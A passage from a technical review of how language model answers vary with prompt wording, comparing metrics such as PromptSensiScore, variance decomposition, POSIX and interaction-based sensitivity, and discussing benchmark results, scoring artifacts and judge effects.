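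Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness, but add that some uses, such as coding assistants, may need a stricter standard. Accurate models also meet this threshold more easily. With 12 prompts, any model that averages at least 96% will have a PSS below 0.1, even if all its errors depend on wording.

### The item part and the prompt part

Variance in correctness has two sources in this kind of table: some questions are harder than others, and the same question can be right under one prompt and wrong under another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two with the law of total variance. Let $p_i$ be the average for question $i$ and $\bar p$ the average for the whole table. Each result's deviation from the overall average is the sum of two deviations:

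$$Y_{ij}-\bar p = (p_i-\bar p)+(Y_{ij}-p_i).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the table gives two squared terms and a cross term. The cross term is zero because the deviations $Y_{ij}-p_i$ add up to zero within each question. For right-or-wrong answers, this leaves

$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{prompt part}}.$$

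In the example, 7 of the 12 answers are correct, so the total variance is $\tfrac{7}{12}\times\tfrac{5}{12}\approx 0.243$. Questions 1 and 3 contribute nothing to the prompt part because their results never change. Questions 2 and 4 each have a variance of $\tfrac23\times\tfrac13\approx0.222$, so the average over all four questions is 0.111. This average is the prompt part, which is 46% of the total. The item part is the remaining 0.132.

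Suppose a model answers two questions under two templates. It answers only the first correctly under template 1 and only the second correctly under template 2. Its accuracy is 50% under both templates, although whether it answers each question correctly depends on the template.

| Measure | Four questions, three templates | Two questions that flip in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy spread | 25 points | 0 |
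| Standard deviation over templates | 12 points | 0 |
| Worst-prompt accuracy | 25% | 0% |
| PromptSensiScore | 0.33 | 1 |
| Prompt part | 0.111 | 0.25 |
| Prompt part as a share of total variance | 46% | 100% |

The prompt part includes both differences in average accuracy between templates and differences in which questions each template helps or hurts. The accuracy spread and the standard deviation over templates reflect only the differences in average accuracy, which is why they disagree with the prompt part. In the larger example, those differences account for only 0.014 of the 0.111, and the rest comes from templates affecting questions differently.

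PSS contains the same information as the prompt part when each answer is scored as right or wrong. If $k$ of $n$ prompts give a correct answer, $k(n-k)$ pairs of prompts disagree, so PSS equals the prompt part times $2n/(n-1)$. With three prompts, the factor is 3. The prompt part tends to be too low when there are few prompts, because each question's average is computed from the same few results. The factor corrects for this, so PSS is comparable across studies that use different numbers of prompts, as long as they draw the prompts in the same way.

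The share can be misleading when a model is nearly always right. If a model answers ten questions under ten templates and makes one mistake, the prompt part is 91% of the variance, even though the model is accurate and stable. Romanou and colleagues, who attribute up to half of a model's variance to prompts, add up the parts over several benchmarks before dividing. This gives little weight to benchmarks with little variance, but the size of the prompt part is still worth reporting alongside its share.

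### Measures without an answer key

Question 3 is wrong under every template, so it adds nothing to PSS or the prompt part, even if the model gives three different wrong answers. Errica and colleagues measure changes in the answer itself. For a classification task with $C$ possible answers, they define sensitivity as

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} p(y\mid x)\,\ln p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(y\mid x)$ is the average probability of answer $y$ to question $x$ over all the rewordings. This is the entropy of the answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If question 3 has four options and the model picks a different wrong one each time, its sensitivity is 0.79. If the model picks the same wrong option each time, it is 0.

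Errica and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of zero, so $p(y\mid x)$ was essentially the fraction of rewordings that led to each answer. At higher temperatures, the formula would combine the effect of rewording with the model's uncertainty under any single wording. For example, a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability under every wording would have a sensitivity of 1, even though the wording makes no difference.

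A second measure, consistency, does require labels. It compares the answer distributions of two questions from the same class, $p$ and $q$:

$$\text{consistency} = 1-\tfrac12\sum_y |p(y)-q(y)|.$$

Errica and colleagues interpret high consistency in a sensitive model as a sign that the same rewordings cause similar mistakes throughout the class, so a better prompt could fix them together. However, averaging over the rewordings discards the information about which one caused which mistake. If the model's answers to two questions flip in opposite directions between the same two options, the questions have a consistency of 1, even though any rewording that corrects one answer makes the other wrong.

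Sensitivity proved useful for finding weak prompts. Errica and colleagues used 30 rewordings to measure how sensitive Llama 3 was on questions from TREC, a dataset in which a model must classify what a question is about. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, such as "When was the telephone invented?" Much of the apparent brittleness came from an ambiguous instruction, because the prompt hadn't made clear that these questions belonged in the class "Number". After they added a sentence explaining that, correct classifications of the ten questions rose from 152 to 259 out of 300.

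Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, use probabilities so that they can also cover open-ended replies. Let $y_j$ be the model's response to prompt $x_j$, and let $L_j$ be its length in tokens. For $N$ prompts with the same intent, their index is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}.$$

To compute $\psi$, a researcher generates a response to each prompt, then measures how much the model's probability for that response changes when each of the other prompts replaces the original. Averaging $\psi$ over a dataset gives POSIX. A value of 0.7 means that switching prompts typically doubles or halves a response's per-token probability.

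POSIX measures sensitivity rather than brittleness. For the shirt question in the first section, $\psi$ is 0.15 for the rewording that left the answer correct but only 0.10 for the one that made it wrong.

Chatterjee and colleagues made 60 variants of each prompt: 20 with typos, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases. They calculated the index for each type of variant together with the original prompt, and also for a mixture of the three types. The table shows results for prompts without worked examples, on MMLU's multiple-choice questions and on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions.

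| Model | Dataset | Typos | Templates | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 0.08 | 1.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | MMLU | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B | Alpaca | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Alpaca | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

Across the eight models in the main comparison, changing the template had by far the largest effect on responses to multiple-choice questions, and paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on responses to open-ended ones. Some of the template effect may be superficial, because the MMLU responses were five tokens long and a new layout could change the text around the chosen letter without changing the letter.

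Adding one worked example usually lowered the index, but using a larger model or training it to follow instructions did not reliably do so. For Mistral-7B on MMLU, one example cut the template score from 1.22 to 0.20. For the version trained to follow instructions, it only fell from 1.46 to 1.39.

The main drawback of POSIX is the amount of computation, which grows with the square of the number of variants. A set of 21 prompts requires 420 comparisons per question, or about 5.9 million for a benchmark of 14,000 questions. POSIX also requires the probability that the model assigns to a response supplied by the researcher, so it can't be used with models that return only text.

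### Sampling noise

If a researcher runs each prompt only once, the measured prompt variance includes random variation between runs. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording, and sampling alone causes its errors. With 11 wordings and one run each, its expected worst-prompt accuracy is only 31% and its expected PSS is 0.18, well above the 0.1 threshold. About nine-tenths of the variance would appear in the prompt part, although the wording has no effect.

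Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt once and therefore describe their prompt part as an upper bound. Repeated runs allow a three-way split:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{i}\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid i]\big)}_{\text{item}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_{j}(\mathbb E[Y\mid i,j])\big]}_{\text{prompt}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_{i,j}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid i,j)\big]}_{\text{run}}.$$

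Here $i$ is the question and $j$ is the prompt. The middle term measures how much the average result varies between prompts, and the last term is the variance between runs of the same prompt. For example, suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time with one prompt and 50% of the time with another. The variance within that question is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the prompts and 0.17 from sampling, so most of it is noise even though rewording has a large effect.

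An average over a few runs is noisy, so with $R$ runs per prompt, the variance between the prompts' averages includes $1/R$ of the run variance, which the researcher has to subtract. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same law of total variance to separate differences between questions from differences between repeated answers, with a single prompt per question.

Sampling noise is large enough to matter. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in its results to repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt. *AlienBench* (2026), which has models invent creatures from other planets, tests five paraphrases with ten responses each. It still acknowledges that sampling noise may explain why few pairs of wordings ranked the models similarly enough to meet its standard.

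*ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only about 1% of variance to repeated runs, but that figure covers only shifts in a system's overall score from one run to the next. Ups and downs on individual questions mostly cancel out in that score. About a quarter of the variance remains unexplained after the analysis accounts for each system's performance on each question, and much of this is probably the same system getting the same question right in one run and wrong in another.

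Some researchers instead compare standard deviations. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) calculates the standard deviation of a model's response to each survey question once over 10 random seeds with one prompt ($\sigma_{\text{seed}}$) and once over 30 prompts at a temperature of zero ($\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$). A ratio $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}/\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ above 1 means that rewording the question changes the response more than rerunning it does. The paper leaves $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ undefined when refusals leave fewer than two valid responses, because a value of zero would make refusal look like perfect stability.

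The ratio of the standard deviation between prompts to the standard deviation between runs depends heavily on the temperature. Suppose there are two possible answers, and one prompt gives the correct answer a probability of 52.5% while another gives it 47.5%. If the researcher samples many times from both, the standard deviation is 0.025 between prompts and 0.5 between runs, so the ratio is 0.05. At a temperature of zero, the first prompt is always right and the second always wrong, so the deviation between prompts rises to 0.5. Dividing this by the earlier deviation between runs gives a ratio of 1. A temperature of zero removes most of the sampling noise, but it can also turn a small difference in probability into opposite answers.

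### How many prompts are enough?

The number of rewordings needed depends on what the researcher wants to estimate. Cao and colleagues found that ten paraphrases were enough to reflect the variability in their scores. Errica and colleagues found that using more than 30 rewordings made little difference overall, but on TREC, 30 were too few to distinguish Llama 3's consistency from that of random guessing.

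Estimating an average takes the fewest prompts. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 5 points across templates. A score from one template then has a typical error of 5 points, however many questions the benchmark contains, while an average over 25 templates has a typical error of 1 point. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* explains that rerunning the same prompt reduces only the run-to-run noise, and that reducing the error due to the choice of prompt requires more prompts.

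Estimating the standard deviation itself takes more templates. If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, ten templates estimate it to within about 24%, and 100 to within about 7%. Detecting rare failures takes even more templates. Ten random templates have a 40% chance of including at least one from the worst 5%, while 100 have a 99% chance.

Testing 100 templates on all 14,000 or so MMLU questions would take 1.4 million runs, so researchers have looked for ways to test fewer combinations. FormatSpread searches only for the best and worst templates, using half its runs for each. To find the best, it uses Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each template, draws a random value from each range and tests the template with the highest draw on a few more questions. It then uses the results to narrow that template's range, and repeats the process. With 320 templates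 and 51,200 runs, Sclar and colleagues came within 1 point of the true spread, compared with 4 points when they divided the runs equally among the templates.

PromptEval, from Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates how accuracy is distributed over all the templates. It borrows a model from educational testing, where different students may answer different questions. In its simplest form, each template $i$ has a quality $\theta_i$, each question $j$ has a difficulty $\beta_j$, and the probability of a correct answer is

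$$P(Y_{ij}=1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a small set of template–question pairs, so that every template and every question appears about equally often.
2. Run the language model on those pairs and fit the qualities and difficulties by logistic regression.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy by combining its observed results with predictions for the questions it skipped.
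4. Sort the estimates and read off the quantiles, such as the median or the lowest 5%.

On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the quantiles for 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full, or about 280 questions per template. A template's raw accuracy would have a standard error of up to 3 points, partly because some templates would happen to get easier questions. The statistical model corrects for this, and can also use information about the templates and questions, such as their embeddings, to improve the estimates.

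Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as what an inexperienced user might get. The 5% quantile reflects inexperienced users' results only if the templates resemble the prompts they write.

The saving also depends on the formula's assumption that a template with a higher $\theta_i$ improves the chances of a correct answer on every question, so no template can help one question and hurt another. For the two questions that flip in opposite directions, PromptEval would correctly estimate that both templates score 50%, but it would find no effect of the template on either question. PromptEval can therefore estimate the accuracy spread or the median with fewer evaluations, but measuring the prompt part still requires testing the same questions under several prompts.

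## How much do current models vary, and how much of it comes from the scoring?

Two recent studies reach different conclusions about how brittle language models still are, though their results differ less. Romanou and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 lose several points of accuracy when questions contain typos or stray spaces. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported brittleness comes from how researchers score the answers. Clean rewording hardly changes a capable model's average score, but messy text lowers it, and individual answers change more often than one would expect from the averages.

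### Accuracy losses on Brittlebench

The October 2026 revision of Brittlebench covers eight models and eight benchmarks. Six benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are GSM8K (maths problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python functions). Romanou and colleagues report results on these two for two open models.

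Word-level edits add typos or spaces, split or merge words, or delete very common words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the text. Other edits add a persona or an emotional appeal, or paraphrase the question with GPT-4o. The table shows average accuracy on the six multiple-choice benchmarks with no worked examples in the prompt, then the points lost with the most harmful edit of each kind.

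| Model | Unedited accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Persona or emotion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
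| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each loss comes from the worst edit in its group, so it overstates the effect of a typical edit. Claude lost 6.5 points with runs of spaces in the text, but 4.3 with typos. The edits are also heavy. By default, each word has a 50% chance of a typo. The spacing edit inserts up to ten spaces after about one character in ten, so a 200-character question gets about 20 gaps, many of them inside words. Few people type like that, though text copied from a badly scanned document can look similar.

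The differences between models are uncertain because losses vary widely across benchmarks. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks, they got 95% intervals of 4 to 10 points for Claude's word-level loss and 4 to 17 for GPT-5's. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which evaluators often choose to save computation, so it might do better with its normal settings. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more robust.

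Padding hardly affected the commercial models, and Claude's score rose by 1.5 points with extra spaces around the text. No model except GPT-5 lost more than about a point from paraphrasing, and the Llama 3.1 models did slightly better on paraphrased questions. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points, but the interval runs from 0.7 to 12.4, so the loss probably comes mainly from a few benchmarks.

Adding more typos lowered accuracy fairly steadily in a further test of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Combining two kinds of edit lowered it more than either alone. On MMLU, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, and the result depended on the order of the edits.

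### Rankings and shares of variance

A single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, but some of these changes were swaps between two models with almost the same score. The rank correlation measures how much the order changed. For six models, it is 1 when the order stays the same, 0.94 when two neighbours swap, and 0.66 when one model moves three places.

Without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation, 0.82 after adding typos and 0.63 after padding with line breaks. Some edits therefore did little more than reorder models with similar scores, but padding could change which models looked strong.

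Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in correctness to prompts for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper bounds, and harsher edits to the prompts would raise them for every model.

On MMLU and GPQA, the prompt accounted for over half of the variance, while on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks the difficulty of the questions mattered more. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models now have similar knowledge of what MMLU and GPQA test, so they differ mainly in robustness. Guessing is another possible explanation, at least for GPQA's very hard questions. If a model doesn't know any of the answers and its guesses change with the wording, almost all the variance will be attributed to the prompt.

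### Reasoning before answering

Letting a model reason before it answers helps only a little. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 with and without a chain of thought on questions with typos, missing common words or extra spaces.

| | Unedited questions | Edited questions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without chain of thought | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With chain of thought | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

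The loss was about 15% smaller with reasoning, a difference that is statistically significant but would matter little to a user. Both losses are well below the 4.3 and 6.5 points Claude lost to typos and extra spaces in the main test, possibly because this comparison left out every question where the software couldn't find an answer in the model's reply. If so, part of the loss in the main test comes from replies the software couldn't read, and the rest from wrong answers.

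The edits also seemed to affect Claude's reasoning. GPT-5 rated it 2 to 3 points lower out of 100 on edited questions, and gave higher ratings to reasoning that led to correct answers. But GPT-5's instructions included the correct answer, so its ratings may partly reflect whether the reasoning supported that answer.

### Scoring an answer the model didn't write

Many multiple-choice evaluations use log-likelihood scoring instead of grading a written answer. This method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as the model's answer.

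Suppose a model is about to write "The correct answer is C". Right after the prompt, it might give "The" a probability of 99%, "A" 0.2% and "C" 0.1%. Log-likelihood scoring records A, the likelier of the two letters, and marks the model wrong, even though its written answer is C. A different template can reverse the order of these two small probabilities without changing the written answer.

Hua and colleagues tested how much this matters. They ran four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. All the models used greedy decoding. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

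The effect was largest for Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC. With log-likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points.

The judge also made the rankings of the four open models more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

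| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four models gives a correlation of 0.8, so the order on GPQA still changed a good deal. Including the three commercial models raises the judged correlation on GPQA to 0.90. But this is a weaker test of stability if those models are so far ahead of the open models that no change of template would close the gap.

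On these benchmarks, Hua and colleagues changed the output being scored as well as the scoring method. The judge graded an answer that the model had written freely, whereas log-likelihood scoring used only the probabilities right after the prompt. Those probabilities did change with the template, so the model was sensitive in that sense, but they weren't a good guide to what a user would have read.

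Benchmarks with written answers allow a cleaner comparison. For NarrativeQA, which asks about long stories, the usual method counts the words a reply shares with the reference answer. Using the judge instead made the rankings more consistent, with a correlation of 0.87. For MATH, the usual method is a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The program and the judge both gave a correlation of 0.96, so a well-designed program can produce rankings as consistent as the judge's.

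A judge could also create false stability by accepting almost any answer. This seems unlikely here, since human annotators mostly agreed with Gemini's decisions, and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge gave very similar results for the open models. The choice of judge mattered more for Gemini's own answers, where the standard deviation across templates was 2 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini.

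### Stable averages and changing answers

A model's answers can change from template to template even when its average accuracy varies by only half a point. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct under at least one template and wrong under at least one other.

They also report Fleiss's kappa ($\kappa$), which measures agreement after allowing for chance. When answers are right or wrong and there are $n$ templates, the prompt part's share of the variance is

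$$\text{prompt share} = (1-\kappa)\,\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last column below shows their published values of kappa, converted by the formula to the same scale as Brittlebench's results.

| Benchmark | Model | Questions that changed between right and wrong | Prompt share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 9B | 14% | 22% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 9B | 20% | 25% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 9B | 48% | 30% |
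| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% | 25% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% | 20% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% | 19% |

These shares are rough estimates because each benchmark has only 50 questions. They are well below the half that Romanou and colleagues report for most open models, but not far from the quarter or more that they report for commercial ones. Even with human marking and no random sampling, the template noticeably affects which questions a model gets right.

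The 27% figure may sound more alarming than it should, because a question counts toward it if even one of its 12 results differs. Over all six benchmarks, kappa was 0.81, so two randomly chosen templates disagree on at most 9% of questions. The 27% figure implies that they disagree on at least 4.5%. The top of this range is just under 0.1, the limit for what Zhuo and colleagues treat as high robustness on their PromptSensiScore.

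Gemma-2's results on ARC-Challenge show how stable averages can hide these changes. Its accuracy was about 90% and kappa was 0.77, so two templates would give different results on roughly 4% of questions. If each answer changed independently, accuracy on the 1,172 questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across templates. The observed standard deviation was 0.5 points, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

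Hua and colleagues are right that better scoring removes most of the variation in average accuracy across their templates. Their broader claim, that templates have minimal effect on correctness, fits ARC-Challenge much better than GPQA, where correctness changed on nearly half of the questions. The stable average is reassuring for a developer choosing between templates, but a user who asks one question may still get a wrong answer that another wording would have avoided.

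### Scoring problems in Brittlebench

Hua and colleagues tested cleanly written templates. The most similar edits in Brittlebench are its paraphrases, which lowered most models' scores by about a point or less. The main disagreement is therefore about typos, spaces and padding, and whether poor scoring exaggerates their effect.

Scoring probably accounts for some of the variation caused by padding. When Romanou and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B worked examples and put quotation marks around the text, its accuracy fell from 33% to 11%. A model that guessed at random, or always picked the same letter, would get nearly 25% on these benchmarks. The lower result suggests that the scoring marked many replies wrong for some reason other than a wrong choice, such as an answer in an unexpected format.

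The paper's two versions also suggest that the evaluation method matters. On the unedited questions from the same six benchmarks, Qwen3-32B averaged 55% in the March 2026 version and 82% in the October revision. The researchers probably changed how they ran or scored the model. The 27-point difference is more than three times the largest loss that any edit caused Qwen3-32B in the table of multiple-choice results.

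The two benchmarks that require written solutions have other problems. On HumanEval, word-level edits cut Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%. Romanou and colleagues explain that splitting words in the prompt can lead a model to write code with broken names, such as "numbe r", which then fails the tests. But the prompt contains code that the model has to continue, so splitting a name arguably changes the task. Experts and an AI judge checked whether the edits preserved meaning only on the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

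On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 20%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 54% to 49%. Adding a persona or emotional appeal raised Llama's accuracy to 66%. The persona may have changed how the model presented its final answer, and so how often the scoring software recognized it, since an irrelevant persona seems unlikely to make a model 12 points better at arithmetic. Having a judge mark the same replies would help settle this.

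The word-level results are more convincing. Claude still lost 2.8 points in the comparison that excluded unreadable answers, and every model in the main table lost more than 6 points with the worst word-level edit. Poor scoring may inflate those losses but is unlikely to explain all of them.

### When the judge adds variation

Using a model as a judge can also add variation, especially when it grades quality instead of checking for a known answer. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 12,000 instructions ten times each, for tasks such as coding and creative writing. Qwen-plus answered the originals and the rewrites, 132,000 prompts in total, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100.

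For each instruction, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 11 grades. Instructions with higher means tended to have lower standard deviations:

$$\text{mean} \approx 93.6 - 1.08\times\text{standard deviation}, \qquad R^2=0.70.$$

They call this a scaling law and suggest that quality and robustness have common causes in the language of a prompt. A simpler explanation is that a few bad answers lower the mean and raise the standard deviation. If all 11 answers to an instruction score 95, the standard deviation is zero. If one of them scores 40 instead, the mean falls to 90 and the standard deviation rises to about 16. Grades near the top of the scale also have little room to vary.

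Some of the spread probably comes from the grading. The judge saw all 11 answers together and was told to use the whole scale and give different scores even when the differences were subtle. Two equally useful answers could therefore get different grades, which would count as sensitivity to the prompt. Each version of the prompt also got only one answer, so the spread includes any random variation between runs.

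Some of the rewrites also change the meaning. One type adds vague phrases such as "roughly" and "if applicable", and another surrounds the task with unrelated facts or fiction. The judge graded every answer against the original instruction, so a model that acted on "roughly" could lose points for following the prompt it was given.

Xie and colleagues also looked for words that were more common in instructions with high, stable grades. These tended to be technical terms, such as "algorithm", and explicit directions, such as "compare and contrast". They then built a tool that adds such language to prompts and tested it on 2,000 samples for each of six kinds of task.

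| Task | Mean grade before | Mean grade after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Maths | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Health questions | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The standard deviation fell on every task, but the new prompts often ask for something more specific. In one example, a request for a Python function that sorts a list becomes a request for QuickSort, a particular sorting method. Answers vary less when the prompt rules out most alternatives. The narrower prompt is useful if the user wants QuickSort, but it doesn't make the model more robust to different wordings of the original request. In creative writing, where variety can be valuable, the average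 grade fell by 6 points.

### Changes that don't reach the answer

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how the template affects the way words combine to influence a prediction, instead of marking answers. One example is the idiom "green hand", which means a beginner, though neither word suggests that on its own.

For a set of words $S$, they define the interaction as

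$$I_S=\sum_{S'\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\,v(S'),$$

where $v(S')$ is the log-odds of the correct answer with every word outside $S'$ masked. For two words, this is the log-odds with both words visible, minus the log-odds with each word alone, plus the log-odds with neither. If those values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the interaction is 1.5. The template stays in place throughout, and only words in the question and its options are masked.

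The main measure compares each interaction under two templates. Qin and colleagues first rescale the interactions so that the strongest one under each template has a size of 1, then keep those above 0.1 under either template. If an interaction has the value $a$ under one template and $b$ under the other, its score is

$$\frac{|a-b|}{\tfrac12\left(|a|+|b|\right)}.$$

The score is 0 if the interaction stays the same and 2 if it changes sign. The model's Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) is the average score over interactions, pairs of templates and questions.

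Fifty open models were tested on ARC and MMLU with five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Their IPS scores ran from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is high, since an interaction would have to shrink to about 22% of its original strength to get that score. Even when two templates led to the same answer, most of the strong interactions changed sign or at least doubled or halved.

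The evidence doesn't fully support Qin and colleagues' view that this is hidden instability in the model's reasoning. Their formula can exactly reproduce any function of the masked words, so an exact match doesn't show that the model reasons with these interactions. Their finding that a small fraction of interactions reproduces the output well is better support. But many interactions can change while their total stays almost the same. Because of rescaling, a change in the strongest interaction also alters the values of all the others.

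IPS is therefore a measure of sensitivity. Models with higher scores tended to give less consistent answers, so it has some connection with brittleness. But it takes far more computation than comparing answers. For a question with 13 words, including its options, the model has to process all 8,192 combinations of masked and visible words for each template.

The comparisons between models are more informative than the absolute scores. Qin and colleagues link four factors to lower sensitivity:

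- Training a model to follow instructions lowered its score in almost every pair they compared.
- Within a family of models, larger ones had lower scores.
- Dense models, which use all their weights for every token, had lower scores than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their subnetworks. This remained true when the models used a similar number of weights per token.
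- Worked examples lowered the score, and for most models the first example made the biggest difference.

All four factors mainly stabilized interactions between small numbers of words. Interactions involving more than two-thirds of the words remained very sensitive. The same patterns appeared on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased instructions.

Brittlebench gives some evidence that larger models are less sensitive, although the differences are small. The worst word-level edit lowered Llama 3.1's score by 9.4 points at 8 billion parameters and 7.1 at 70 billion, and larger Qwen3 models also lost slightly less than smaller ones. By contrast, Chatterjee and colleagues used POSIX and found that neither size nor instruction training reliably lowered sensitivity.

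The evidence on worked examples is also mixed. Adding one example usually lowered POSIX, as it did IPS. But in four of Romanou and colleagues' six open models, the worst kind of padding caused a larger loss when the prompt included examples. For Qwen3-8B, the loss grew from 16 to 27 points. Examples may make the model's probabilities more stable under small layout changes without protecting it from unusual padding. The scoring problems with padded prompts could also explain the difference.

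### Do people vary too?

People's answers also depend on a question's wording, so perfect consistency may not be the right standard for models. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave similar sets of reworded instructions to human annotators and five open models. The tasks were subjective, such as rating how offensive a text is or naming the emotion it expresses.

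Each model labelled each text 100 times per prompt, at a temperature of 0.6, so the researchers could compare the distribution of labels under different prompts. The human part of the study covered two tasks with ten prompts each, and ten people labelled each text under each prompt. Groups of ten can differ considerably by chance, so results for a single text mean little.

Both people and models changed their judgments when the instructions used different labels or a different label format. That seems reasonable, because adding levels to a scale, or using stronger words for the same levels, slightly changes the task. A measure of prompt variance that includes these label changes will count some behaviour that is normal in people as brittleness.

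Typos and reversed label order leave the requested judgment the same, and they had little effect on people but more on the models. The tasks have no answer key, so the study can't show whether the models became less accurate. But its results fit Brittlebench's finding that messy text causes more trouble than clean paraphrases, and they make it harder to dismiss models' sensitivity to typos as variation that people show too.

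## Do Jacobian measures predict sensitivity to rewording?

Some evidence suggests that Jacobian measures can rank related models by their sensitivity to rewording, but it comes from only two or three models per family. A model's confidence helps predict which of its answers will change, and measuring it takes less compute than a Jacobian measure. No published study of text-only models appears to have compared a Jacobian norm with confidence on the same questions and rewordings.

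### Models, questions and wordings

A measure could predict which model is more sensitive, which questions a model will answer differently when someone rewords them, or which rewording will change the answer. Predicting one of these well doesn't imply predicting the others well. Novak and colleagues found that average Jacobian norms predicted well which image classifiers generalized well, but norms for single images predicted poorly which ones a network got wrong. Similarly, a measure that identifies questions whose answers change easily may not show whether a typo or a paraphrase is more likely to change them.

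A first-order approximation shows what a forecast needs. Let $m$ be the lead of the model's answer over its closest competitor, in logits. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of that lead with respect to the hidden state, and $\Delta h$ the change in the hidden state when someone rewords the prompt. The answer changes when the lead falls below zero, which happens approximately when

$$m + g_m\cdot\Delta h < 0.$$

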